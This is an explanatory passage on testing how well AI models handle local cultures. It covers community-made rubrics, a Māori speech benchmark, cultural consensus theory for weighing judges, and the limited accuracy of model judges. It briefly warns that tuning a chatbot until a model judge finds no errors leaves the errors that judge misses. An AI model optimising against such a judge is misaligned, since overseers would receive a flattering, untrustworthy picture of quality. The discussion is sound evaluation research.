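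The rubrics GPT-4o wrote for the same objects varied in quality. Its criteria for the Kasavu saree were close to the community's, but its criteria for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which a blind person could not use.

When a researcher applied the community's rubrics by hand, the results matched the majority of participants on over 80% of the workshop images. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the criteria came from the participants' comments on those same images. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a proper check needs new images and new judgments, much like Harris's test for a supposed cultural rule.

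The researchers then had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 300 new images from five image models, including GPT Image-1 and Flux. They compared its verdicts with those of the researcher who had led the workshops for each object. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. Youden's J is 0 for a judge that marks every image as failing and 1 for a perfect judge.

| Object (50 images each) | Passed by the researcher | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement if every image failed | GPT-4o's J |
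|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% | 0.48 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% | 0.12 |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% | 0.61 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% | 0.75 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% | Not defined |

Agreement was 78% to 88%, but so few images were acceptable that a judge that failed every image would have done at least as well on five of the six objects. The values of J show that GPT-4o could usually tell good images from bad ones, although it recognised only 22% of the acceptable Pallanguzhi boards. These values are rough, since only four of the braille notetakers and five of the drums were acceptable.

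GPT-4o was most reliable on obvious features, such as whether a cane was white (98% agreement). It did worst on shapes and arrangements, such as the dots in a braille cell (39%) and the stern of the racing boat (43%). Participants considered many of the features it misjudged important. An image has to meet every criterion, so one such mistake can change whether it passes.

Nobody compared GPT-4o's verdicts directly with the participants'. If the rubric matches the participants on 80% of images, GPT-4o matches the rubric on 83%, and the errors are independent, GPT-4o would match the participants about 70% of the time, including a few cases in which two errors cancel out.

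Some of what the participants said was lost before GPT-4o was given any images. They disagreed about whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was acceptable, so the rubric does not mention tape. They also disagreed about a third of the workshop images, which a pass or fail result does not show. The rubrics also don't cover who is using an object or on what occasion. An image of a perfect Mridangam could pass even if it showed the drum somewhere nobody would play it, a fault that would have counted as incoherence in the workshops on South Asian images.

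### Small groups and unspoken rules

A common objection to this kind of work is that 10 or 15 people cannot speak for a culture. How much this matters depends on what the researchers want from them. Suppose a share $p$ of a community would raise a particular concern. The chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen people raises it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A group of 11 people has a 91% chance of including someone with a concern that a fifth of the community shares, but only a 43% chance if a twentieth share it. A small group is therefore a reasonable way to find common concerns, though it may miss those of minorities. It is a poor way to measure how common a concern is. If seven of nine people reject an image, plausibly anywhere from about 45% to 94% of the whole community would reject it.

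These figures also depend on random selection, but the South Asian and rubric studies recruited participants through personal and professional networks. A tester can use workshops to find the criteria and then survey a larger, more varied sample to measure how many people agree with each one.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. When Qadri and colleagues asked why an image was wrong, several participants could say only that "there's a vibe". A rubric made from stated reasons will miss whatever they were reacting to. Their judgments can still be useful, just as speakers' judgments about the sounds of their own language are useful even when they can't explain them.

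A tester could adapt the linguist's substitution test to images by showing people in Kumasi two pictures of a funeral that differ only in which relative wears red. If they reject one and accept the other, the tester has found a distinction that matters to them, whether or not they can explain it. This method would take more images than a workshop does, and none of these studies tried it systematically.

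Criteria also go out of date. A participant from Punjab said her mother and grandmother had covered their heads, but she no longer saw women do so, even in villages. Another said the pictures of Pakistan looked like the 1970s. A rubric written by older people might reward those pictures, so testers should record when their criteria were written and ask the community again, especially about clothing, manners and technology.

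Consulting communities again, or consulting more of them, costs money. Johnson and colleagues accept that their method could not cover the thousands of communities whose cultures a general image model may depict. They suggest asking a few members to review a rubric written by a language model, and holding full workshops only if the rubric is badly wrong. This would have worked for the Kasavu saree. However, people may correct the errors in a draft without noticing what it leaves out, much as Samiksha's workers followed the examples they received.

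### Tests that a community owns

In all three projects, researchers kept the final say over the criteria. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, built its own test, Te Taumata, which measures how well software transcribes spoken Māori. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, who work at the station, describe it in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a 2024 conference paper. Te Taumata doesn't test knowledge of customs, but it shows how a test changes when a community controls the whole process.

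The usual alternative was FLEURS, a multilingual speech test whose sentences were translated from Wikipedia. Its Māori section has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. The text mentions Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. In a sentence about heavy traffic, the translator used *taumaha*, which describes physical or emotional weight.

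Te Taumata has 37 speakers from the station's archive and community gatherings. One part, Native Sound, has four speakers born before 1930 who learned Māori in homes with little English. Duncan and colleagues prioritize this part above the others because the community wants to restore that way of speaking. Other parts cover younger speakers, New Zealand English and conversations that switch between Māori and English.

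These priorities affected how the station developed its software. The main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, omits or adds as a share of the words spoken. On Te Taumata, the software's rate fell from 27% to 10%. As the software improved on Native Sound, it became progressively worse on FLEURS. It also became slightly worse on some younger and bilingual speech, which the station accepted.

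Duncan and colleagues take the decline on FLEURS as further evidence that FLEURS does not suit their purpose. The software may also have become worse at transcribing formal speech read aloud. Both explanations could be true, and a company that captions news bulletins might care more about the second. Te Taumata's makers acknowledge that it has gaps too. It favours the Māori of the far north, and most of its bilingual speakers are men because men usually speak at the gatherings where the station recorded them.

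The station withholds the test to protect the community's sovereignty over its language. Outsiders therefore cannot check the scores, including those that compare the station's software with OpenAI's and Meta's. But withholding the test also keeps its recordings and transcripts out of other companies' training data, so a good score is less likely to come from memorised answers.

Te Hiku's wider rules follow the same principle. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, then refused to share it with companies. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), they hold that any project using Māori data must be carried out by Māori and directly benefit them. The Spinoff reported in June 2025 that contributors to the station's archive keep ownership of their data, and that the station's licence forbids using its tools for discrimination or surveillance.

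Others allow more access. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) released recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language, under a licence that lets researchers and African companies use them for free. Other companies must pay, and their fees must fund more isiXhosa data, produced through a local partner with fair pay for speakers. *Swivuriso* (2025), on another South African speech collection, describes a similar licence, NOODL, which has one set of terms for users in Africa and other developing countries and another for users elsewhere.

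The fees may not be enough to support such a collection. Rajab and colleagues project growth from 10 hours of recordings to 893 in a year, but they assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. Income over the year would then total about 16% of the original cost, enough to pay for 1.6 more hours at the same price per hour. Community control also takes time because people have to trust one another and agree on the rules. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) lists this as one limit on how quickly such work can grow.

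### Taking part without power over the model

People can define every criterion in a test and still have no influence over what the developer does with the results. Johnson and colleagues call their workshops consultation and warn that participants may never see better images in the products they use. Qadri and colleagues leave open how developers should act on thick evaluations. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that AI companies are interested in Samiksha but does not name a model that has changed because of it. Te Hiku could act on its results because it built both the test and the software.

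People without power can still judge accurately. A rating of a funeral picture may be accurate even if nobody at the company reads it. But people's understanding of their role can affect what they say. Samiksha's workers became more willing to criticise answers once they understood that they were evaluating the chatbot and were not being evaluated themselves.

The company with the chatbot in Ghana could give people in Kumasi some of this power without letting them build the model. Before the test, it could agree in writing to withdraw the funeral advice if the chatbot fails. A local association could keep the test questions, run them on each new version and give the company only the scores and the reasons for any failures. The association could also revise the criteria when customs change, and the company would have to pay it for that work.

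## Choosing judges and handling disagreement among insiders

Even if a local association in Kumasi owns the funeral test, it still has to choose the people who judge the chatbot's answers, and those judges will sometimes disagree. A majority vote would not show why. One judge may have misremembered a custom, two judges may come from families with different customs, or they may know the same custom but want different things from a chatbot.

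### Who counts as an insider

Test makers usually define insiders by where they have lived and which languages they speak. *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether language models can find cultural errors in other models' writing, recruited 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. All had spent at least half their lives in their country and knew English and its main language. Most came from universities or Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

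The judges needed English because they read replies in both languages. In Kumasi, though, the same requirements would exclude an older woman who has organised a dozen funerals but speaks only Twi and has never used a research website. *JuICE* acknowledges that its data may over-represent the errors that younger and better-educated people notice.

Some members of a culture also know far more about a subject than others. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) describe how the anthropologist James Boster led Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. He took agreement with others as a sign of knowledge and concluded that women knew more than men. The anthropologist Linda Garro found that older women and healers agreed more about illness than younger women and non-healers.

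The association should therefore choose judges for their experience of funerals as well as where they live. Some judges should have recently received funeral money, not only given it, because the bereaved are the people a badly chosen gift would offend.

Local institutions can reach people who are not online, but they have biases of their own. A church or a chief's office may send people who share its views, or who hesitate to contradict one another. Qadri and colleagues relied on local partners to find a varied group, but this helps only with the social divisions that the partners recognise. The association could recruit through a church, a mosque, a traders' group and an online notice, and record how it found each judge. If the ratings differ by route, recruiting through only one would have given a misleading result.

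### A dispute that more judges would not settle

Participants in the Pakistani workshop disagreed over pictures of women. The one who defended traditional clothes called crop tops "very me" but did not expect to see one in a picture of a bazaar. Another, who suggested showing a modern woman in one picture out of four, complained elsewhere that the images made Pakistan look two centuries out of date.

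The two participants disagreed about whether the pictures should show what is typical or correct a foreign stereotype. Neither denied that some Pakistani women wear Western clothes. Adding judges would show which aim is more popular, but not that the participant with the less popular aim had misunderstood Pakistan.

A tester should therefore separate questions of knowledge from questions of preference. "What do most women wear in this bazaar?" is a question of knowledge, because it has an answer that people may or may not know. "Should one picture in four show Western clothes?" is a question of preference. The funeral test includes both kinds, since who should receive the money is a question of knowledge, but whether the chatbot should recommend the customary amount to a clerk who can't afford it is a question of preference.

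### Estimating the answers from agreement

When a question tests knowledge, the tester may not know the right answer or which judges to trust. Romney and colleagues developed cultural consensus theory to estimate both from how much the judges agree. People who know a custom give the same answer, while people who don't know it guess, so their answers match only by chance.

The theory gives each person a competence, $D$, which is the share of questions to which that person knows the shared answer. On the others, the person guesses among $L$ options. Two people's answers match when both know the answer, when one knows it and the other guesses it, or when both make the same guess. The expected share of matching answers, $M$, is

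$$M_{12} = D_1D_2 + \frac{1 - D_1D_2}{L}$$

Rearranging the equation removes the matches due to guessing:

$$\frac{LM_{12} - 1}{L - 1} = D_1D_2$$

The left side is the corrected agreement, and it equals the product of the two competences.

Suppose Ama, Kofi and Esi separately answer 200 yes-or-no questions about funerals in Kumasi. Ama and Kofi give the same answer to 156 of them, or 78%, so their corrected agreement is (2 × 0.78 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.56. Ama and Esi match on 148, which gives 0.48, and Kofi and Esi match on 142, which gives 0.42. Ama's competence is then

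$$D_{Ama} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42}} = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$$

Kofi's competence is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 and Esi's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so the tester has found all three competences without an answer key. Two people would not be enough, because an agreement of 0.56 could come from competences of 0.8 and 0.7 or from many other pairs. With more than three people, the agreements rarely match any set of competences exactly, so a computer finds the set that fits best.

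The competences then determine how much weight each person's answer gets. Ama knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so she is right 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. Kofi's odds are about 5.7 to 1 and Esi's are 4 to 1. If Ama answers yes to a question and the other two answer no, we multiply Kofi's odds by Esi's to get odds of about 22.7 to 9 in favour of no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the answer is no is about 72%.

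A better-informed minority can count for more than its numbers. In an example with four students, Romney and colleagues estimated one student's competence at 0.91 and the others' at 0.77, 0.37 and 0.13. When the best student disagreed with the other three, the calculation made the two answers almost equally likely to be correct.

The tester can now score a model on the same 200 questions. Suppose its corrected agreement is 0.40 with Ama, 0.35 with Kofi and 0.30 with Esi. Dividing each figure by that person's competence gives 0.5 every time, so the model has learned about half of the shared answers, fewer than Esi knows. Its raw score would be 75%, because it would also get half of the remaining questions right by guessing. If the three results differed widely, the model might have learned one family's version of the custom.

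Romney and colleagues tested the method on 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions with known answers, which they gave to 41 students in California. Competences estimated from the students' agreement with one another alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It failed on whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, because most of the students wrongly thought so.

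People's shared belief is a large part of what makes an answer about a funeral custom right. But insiders' agreement can't settle whether papaya leaves help with dengue, which is more like the question about *Spartacus*.

The method needs few people if they know the subject well. For yes-or-no questions, nine judges with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of the questions with 99% confidence. At an average of 0.5, 23 judges are needed. These figures apply only if the judges share one set of answers. Nine members of the same church could meet that condition and reach high confidence in answers that are wrong for their Muslim neighbours.

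### Checking whether there is one set of answers

Cultural consensus theory rests on three assumptions. Every question has one correct answer for everyone in the sample. People answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same things. And each person's competence is the same on every question, so the questions are equally difficult.

In simulations, fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm. Keeping the judges' answers independent needs more care. A participant in Sri Lanka said that after a group discussion, everyone would have "a more keen eye" for the next picture. This is a good reason to hold discussions, but to collect each person's answers first, as Qadri and colleagues did.

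The formula also assumes that people who don't know an answer are equally likely to guess any of the options. Two judges who answer yes to all 200 questions would match every time and get a competence of 1, whatever they know. Romney and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with covariance, a measure of agreement that a tendency to favor one answer does not distort.

To test whether one set of answers is enough, the tester puts the corrected agreements for all pairs in a table. If the theory fits, each pair's figure will be close to the product of the two people's competences. Factor analysis splits the table into patterns, called factors, and gives each an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. The first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and everyone should have a positive value on the first factor. For the 41 students, the first two eigenvalues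 were 13.95 and 2.71.

Susan Weller asked residents of a town in Guatemala to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold medicine. Their answers about contagion pass the test, but their answers about medicine fail it. On contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. All 24 people agreed that measles was contagious and arthritis was not, and their average competence was 0.82.

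On hot and cold medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20% of the variance, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first factor. The researchers then analysed the other 12 separately, in case there were two cultures, but found no dominant factor there either. They concluded that these residents had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases needed hot or cold medicine. An ethnographer who had interviewed only one confident resident might have mistaken that person's view for a shared rule.

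The test can also miss a real division. Suppose Christian and Muslim judges in Kumasi give opposite answers to a quarter of the yes-or-no questions, and everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own group's customs. The corrected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between two members of the same group, and 0.75 × 0.64 − 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.32 between members of different groups.

With equal numbers from each group, the first eigenvalue is three times the second, (0.64 + 0.32) / (0.64 − 0.32), and everyone's value on the first factor is positive. A tester could easily accept this as one culture, although the answer key would be arbitrary on a quarter of the questions. The problem would show up in the second factor, with Christians on one side and Muslims on the other. Testers should therefore check who is on each side of the second factor even when the first is large.

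If the judges' answers fail the test, the tester should first reread the questions, since an ambiguous translation can also produce scattered answers. The tester should then divide the judges by something known in advance, such as religion or age, and repeat the analysis in each group. If each group passes, the tester needs a separate answer key for each. If no group passes, there is no key for scoring the chatbot, and a good reply would be that people in Kumasi differ.

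### Reporting disagreement

The association has to report something to the company even without a shared key. Suppose 20 Christians and 10 Muslims rate two of the chatbot's replies from 1 ("would offend") to 5 ("just right"), and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as acceptance.

| Report | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accepted, 18 to 12 | Accepted, 18 to 12 |
| Acceptance by subgroup | 17 of 20 Christians, 1 of 10 Muslims | 12 of 20 Christians, 6 of 10 Muslims |
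| Number of people giving each rating, 1 to 5 | 10, 2, 0, 3, 15 | 2, 10, 0, 15, 3 |

The vote makes the two replies look equally good. The subgroup scores show that nearly all the Muslim judges rejected Reply A, and the full distribution shows that ten people thought it would offend, compared with two for Reply B. A company that wants to avoid offence should prefer Reply B, or have the chatbot ask about the family's religion before giving the advice in Reply A.

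A majority vote is adequate for questions with one shared answer, where the minority has probably made a mistake. Subgroup scores are better if a division is known or suspected, but they need more judges. If 6 of 10 Muslim judges accept a reply, the share of all Muslims in Kumasi who would accept it could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%. The tester should also choose the subgroups before seeing the ratings, because comparing enough subgroups will turn up a difference by chance.

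Full distributions preserve the most information, and a tester can compare them with the range of answers a model gives. But they don't determine whether a reply passes, so the association and the company have to agree on a rule beforehand. They might agree to withdraw any reply that more than a tenth of either group thinks would cause offense.

Asking the same judges again a few weeks later helps distinguish disagreement from carelessness. In Boster's study, the people who agreed most with others also agreed most with their own earlier answers, which suggests that much of the remaining variation was guesswork. If the Muslim judges in Kumasi reject Reply A both times, their rejection is unlikely to be careless.

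### Whether a model can find what insiders notice

People in Kumasi cannot read every reply from every new version of the chatbot, so the company will want a model to do some of the judging. Whether that is safe depends on the task.

The hardest task is finding errors without help. The *JuICE* team collected 1,050 replies in which models wrote stories, suggested ideas or gave everyday advice. Some of the errors are factual, but a fact-check would miss many others. A story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. One set in Indonesia presented jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

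Two native speakers marked the errors in each reply, and so did Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. People then checked every marked passage, and the team kept only the 7,470 that all the checkers accepted. Ten other models then tried to find these errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it flagged matched one. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.51 out of 1.

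No model detected more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The six best models found 36% to 72% of language mistakes but only 19% to 31% of cases where the reply left out something essential to the culture. Gemma 4, an open model, found more errors when given definitions and examples of each kind, but it also raised more false alarms, so its F1 score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44.

The rule that all checkers must agree affects these figures, because *JuICE* counted a flagged error as a false alarm if the two native speakers disagreed about it. The answer key may also favour models from Google and OpenAI, because earlier models from both companies were used to build it, and the two highest F1 scores went to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. When scored only against the errors that people had found, Gemma 4 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched or slightly outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro, though none scored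 above 0.26.

The study also contains good evidence for using models as assistants. People marked an average of 2.3 errors per reply, while the final key has about seven, so people confirmed many errors that only a model had marked, though some may have agreed with the model too readily. Models were also reasonably good at sorting errors by type once somebody had found them, which is much easier than noticing them. On a sample of 191, agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) was 0.59 between people and 0.56 between people and the model.

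### Whether a model can apply insiders' criteria

Model judges have less to decide if insiders write the criteria. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, had native speakers write 103 questions with rubrics, 70 for Egyptian Arabic and 33 for Iraqi. One question asks for the Iraqi names for the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes, which come from the notes' colours, red and green. A reply from Meta's Muse Spark earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 for errors such as invented names, so it scored −26/37, or −70%.

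The experts graded 302 replies from three models, and five models then graded the replies with the same rubrics, though none graded a model from its own company. GPT-5.4 came closest to the experts, with an average difference of 10.2 percentage points, and Grok 4.3 was furthest away at 13.0. All the judges except GPT-5.4 were too lenient on average. All five were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. GPT-5.4's average difference was 12.2 points on cultural questions and 8.2 on linguistic ones.

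These results look much better than those from *JuICE*, but the experts had already done the hardest part, which was finding the errors. They added a penalty to the rubric only after finding that error in the reply, and the judge received the list. A judge that ticked every listed error without reading the reply would have matched the experts on all the penalties. So the lenient judges were often rejecting errors that an expert had found and described. The study measures how well models apply an expert's notes on a particular reply, and a company that still needs those notes saves little of the expert's time.

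It is also unclear how meaningful a 10-point difference is, because only one expert graded each reply. Two Egyptian experts might differ by as much when grading the same replies. Abdoli and colleagues found that the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 67% on Egyptian cultural questions and 17% on Iraqi ones, but nobody can tell how much of that gap is due to the model rather than the graders. Using several graders for each dialect would at least show how much strictness varies within each group.

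In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect cultural errors. They treated texts and answers from nine existing tests, including BLEnD and CulturalBench, as correct, and made faulty versions by substituting wrong answers or having another model insert errors. Their best model, built on Google's Gemma 3, was about 80% accurate at judging whether an example contained an error, compared with 50% for guessing. It outperformed GPT-5 by more than 10%.

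Three annotators checked a sample of 80 English examples with inserted errors. All three agreed that a cultural error was present in 94% of the examples, but they all agreed that every marked passage was part of an error in only 61%. In a wider sample that included other languages, most annotators accepted 90 of the inserted errors, but the detector noticed only 67% of those.

The 80% figure measures agreement with existing answer keys and artificial errors, so the detector can reproduce any faults in those keys. The artificial errors are also limited to mistakes a language model can deliberately generate. For example, a model that lacks information about what jasmine suggests to Indonesians can't deliberately insert an error about it.

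Some of the answer keys come from opinion surveys, where the detector learns to treat the most common answer as correct. In one example, a model playing a typical Malaysian answers "not well at all", and the detector marks this wrong because the most common answer in Malaysia was "not too well". Many real Malaysians would fail this test. Leiter and colleagues themselves warn that it may be biased towards each country's majority opinion.

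### When a model judge brings back an outsider standard

An emic standard stays emic when a model judge applies it, but changes if the model decides what counts as good. For example, if people in Kumasi decide that a reply must name the right relative, and a model checks whether it does, the criterion is still theirs, even if the model applies it inaccurately.

This happened in *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models adapt health advice to a person's culture. The researchers started with profiles of six cultures, including Afghan, Māori and Nepali, which experts had prepared after interviews with the communities. Gemini turned the profiles into lists of norms and values, and the researchers checked that it had invented none. They then created 60 fictional people, each with a random selection of their culture's values. GPT-5.2 wrote conversations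 for these people, wrote checklists of how a good reply should accommodate each person, and scored the replies. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models tested, and it scored highest overall when the models were given the conversations.

Insiders shared their knowledge in the interviews at the start, but GPT-5.2 decided what respecting a norm would mean in practice. For example, one Afghan norm is that a patient may leave decisions to her husband or father. A reply that involves the husband could score well on a checklist, but some Afghan women might think a good adviser would first ask what the patient herself wants. Assigning values at random avoids treating all Afghans as alike, but it may create combinations of values that few Afghans hold.

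To check GPT-5.2's scoring, two people rated 50 replies. They agreed with each other 74% of the time and with GPT-5.2 64% and 62% of the time. If each rating was a choice between two options and nobody favoured either one, cultural consensus theory gives competences of about 0.75 and 0.64 for the people and 0.37 for GPT-5.2. These estimates are rough because only 50 replies were rated, but they don't support Varadarajan and colleagues' description of the scoring as a "robust proxy" for human judgment. The people were also checking whether a reply matched a fictional person's stated preferences, so even perfect agreement would not show that an Afghan patient would welcome the advice.

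The main result also depends on how the checklists score advice that doesn't mention a norm. When GPT-5.2 saw the earlier conversations, it adapted to 52% of the norms that people avoided and only 7% of those they followed. But it scored 47% on the avoided norms without seeing any conversation, presumably because its ordinary advice didn't mention them. Varadarajan's team also attributes the high scores on avoided norms mainly to what models do by default. The low score on followed norms is more informative, if the checklists contain things that patients would want.

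An outsider standard can also return gradually. If a company keeps adjusting its chatbot until a model judge finds no more errors, the remaining errors will be those the judge tends to miss, such as the omissions in *JuICE*. Using several model judges does not solve this, because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar text. If a tester treated three models with a corrected agreement of 0.81 as the only informants, each would get a competence of 0.9, higher than Ama's. Testers should therefore estimate the key from people alone and not let a model break ties.

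Before using a model judge in Kumasi, the association could have several people rate the same 200 replies without seeing the model's verdicts. It could then check whether the model agrees with them as closely as they agree with one another, doing this separately for Christians and Muslims and for each kind of error. The judge should come from a different company than the chatbot.

People would still need to read a random sample of the replies that the judge accepts. If the judge catches 48% of the faulty replies, and 24 of the replies it flags turn out to be faulty, there are probably about 50 faulty replies in total. The other 26 or so are among the replies it accepted, and the association can learn what is wrong with them only from that sample.

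## Combining shared dimensions with local criteria

The company can use the association's test to check whether the chatbot's funeral advice works in Kumasi. If the company also offers the chatbot in Chengdu, in south-western China, it can't use this test to find out whether users there get worse advice, because people in Chengdu would set other criteria. A test made only of shared questions would allow the comparison but could miss much of what matters in either city. Cross-cultural psychologists have faced the same problem since the 1960s, and some built measures with both shared and local parts.

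### From a borrowed measure to a shared one

Berry outlined his sequence in 1969 and developed it over the next twenty years. In *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, Berry (1989) presented it as a way to combine intensive work within one culture with comparisons across many. A researcher begins with a borrowed measure, the imposed etic, then studies each of the other cultures in its own terms to learn which distinctions people there make about the same part of life. The researcher then compares the separate results, keeps what they share as the derived etic, and treats the rest as local.

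The local studies are necessary because a borrowed measure can produce clear scores that mean little. Triandis, Malpass and Davidson (1973), in *Psychology and Culture*, describe Heron's study of Zambian children. Locally developed tests predicted how well the children did at school. Heron also gave them a task from Jean Piaget's theory of child development that checks whether a child understands that an object's weight stays the same when its shape changes. Children who passed it did no better on the local tests than children who failed it. A researcher who used only Piaget's task would have learned little about what helped these children at school.

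Berry (2019), in *Culture + Behaviour + Comparison = Cross-Cultural Psychology*, replaces the borrowed measure as the starting point with existing ethnographies. He recommends reading these to choose the settings, doing fieldwork there, forming hypotheses, measuring individual behaviour with suitable tools, and then comparing. This order suits a chatbot test because a ready-made checklist can influence the people who see it, as the sample questions did in Samiksha.

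Berry also wants researchers to observe a group's culture independently of its members' behaviour, because otherwise they build in the link they hope to find. For a chatbot, this means writing the criteria before reading its replies. The experts who graded Arabic replies instead added penalties for errors they had just found.

In 1976 the psychologist Richard Brislin described a format for the finished questionnaire that combines core items, which measure concerns shared by all the cultures under study, with culture-specific items, which measure concerns in one culture and may not be appropriate elsewhere. He connected this format with two translation techniques. In back-translation, a second translator translates the question back into the original language so that researchers can see what has changed. In decentering, researchers also rewrite the original if a phrase doesn't translate well,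 so that neither version is the master copy.

Brislin's format and Berry's sequence work well together because the format gives testers a place to include local findings, and the sequence gives them a basis for calling an item "core" other than having started with it.

### The Chinese personality inventory

The strongest precedent with human respondents is the work of Fanny Cheung, a psychologist in Hong Kong, and colleagues there and in mainland China. Cheung had earlier adapted an American inventory, the MMPI, for Chinese respondents. Its American standards were an imposed etic, and ordinary Chinese people scored high on some of its mental illness scales partly because answers that were unusual in the United States were common in China.

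For its own inventory, published in 1996, the team collected descriptions of personality from Chinese novels, proverbs, people's accounts of themselves and others, surveys of professionals, and earlier research. Some matched familiar Western traits, such as leadership. Others led to scales that Western inventories lacked, including harmony, face and *ren qing*, the exchange of favours under a relationship's unwritten rules. The team then tested the inventory on more than 2,000 people in mainland China and Hong Kong.

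Triandis and colleagues had predicted that when researchers mix local and shared items in this way, items that work everywhere would join the shared factors and make them more reliable, while culture-specific items would form their own factors. In Cheung's data, *ren qing*, harmony and several other scales formed a factor that the team first called Chinese Tradition and later Interpersonal Relatedness.

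In 2001 the team analysed the inventory together with a standard American measure of the "Big Five" traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Interpersonal Relatedness remained a separate factor that none of the five covered. The team could not have found it with a translation of the American test alone, because that test had too few questions about such relationships. The Chinese inventory, in turn, had no scales for openness. The team added some to the second edition, but in Chinese samples they grouped mainly with the scales for social leadership instead of forming a separate factor.

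The team also found Interpersonal Relatedness outside China, in a mixed group in Hawaii and, using an English version of the inventory, among Chinese Singaporeans and white Americans. In 2004 Emilia Lin and Timothy Church found it among both Chinese and European Americans, although Chinese Americans who had adapted less to American culture scored higher on it. The team eventually replaced "Chinese" in the inventory's name with "Cross-cultural".

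Local study added a candidate dimension to the universal list, as well as dividing that list into national versions, and people far from China also differed on the new dimension. The evidence has limits. Many of the respondents abroad were students, and a factor can appear in two countries without giving comparable averages, which would require measurement invariance. The evidence also doesn't show that returning favours matters equally in both places. But it does show that a tester who uses only a Western list can miss something that would be useful even in the West.

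### A test of advice on returning favours

Chatbot users also ask how to return favours. One might ask what she should do for a colleague who drove her mother to hospital every day for a week. The company wants to test replies to such questions in Kumasi and Chengdu. The local findings in this example are invented.

The borrowed measure is a checklist from the London office. By this checklist, a good reply tells the user to thank the colleague, repay him within days, ask what he would like, and spend no more than she can afford.

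A separate team in each city then asks people of different ages and incomes about the last favour they returned and about one that went wrong, without showing anyone the checklist. Next, the team shows them pairs of replies that differ in one detail, such as whether a gift arrives the next day or at the next festival. It works out rules from their choices and uses them to predict what other residents will say about new cases, as Harris recommended. Once the rules predict well, the team asks about any points on the London checklist that nobody has raised.

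| Criterion | Kumasi | Chengdu | Place in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank him in words | Accepted | Accepted | Core |
| Spend no more than she can afford | Accepted | Accepted | Core |
| Ask him what he would like | Rejected, because he would have to say "nothing" | Rejected for the same reason | Core, but reversed: the reply should not suggest it |
| Repay him within days | Accepted | Rejected, because it looks like a wish to end the relationship | Local, with opposite answers |
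| Bring an older relative to thank him | Raised by residents | Not raised | Local to Kumasi for now |
| Wait until he needs help himself | Not raised | Raised by residents | Local to Chengdu for now |

People in Chengdu may accept a criterion that none of them raised. The teams should therefore try each other's local criteria, as psychologists did when they took the Chinese inventory to Hawaii. If people in Kumasi also think it wise to wait until the colleague needs help, that criterion becomes part of the core, even though the London office never thought of it.

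*Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) proposes an automatic score for how culture-specific a sentence is. It treats cultural knowledge as a continuum from what many regions share to what is unique to one place, which is more realistic than sorting it into "core" and "local". Such a score could help the teams choose which criteria to exchange first, but residents still have to say whether they accept the criteria.

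The core items should also go back to residents after the teams have agreed on the wording. *An emic-etic-emic research cycle for understanding context in under-researched countries* (Galperin, Punnett and colleagues, 2022) includes this step in its method for management research. Both teams may think "Thank him in words" is harmless until someone in Chengdu points out that repeated thanks between close friends sound cold.

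### Two models and one weight

Suppose the company tests two models in Kumasi, and scores each part of the test from 0 to 100.

| Model | Core items | Local items | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 67.5 |

The core items alone rank Model A first, while the average ranks Model B first. If $w$ is the weight of the core items, $C$ the core score and $L$ the local score, the combined score is

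$$S = wC + (1 - w)L$$

The two models tie when $80w + 40(1 - w) = 70w + 65(1 - w)$. This simplifies to $10w = 25(1 - w)$, so $w$ is 25/35, or about 0.71. Model A comes first only if the core items count for more than about 71% of the total.

A tester can set that weight without noticing. If the test has 60 core items and 20 local ones, and the tester reports the percentage of points earned, the core items get a weight of 0.75. Model A then wins by 70 to 68.75. Core items take less work to collect because one set serves every city, so if testers keep adding whichever items are easiest to collect, the test will gradually favour models like A.

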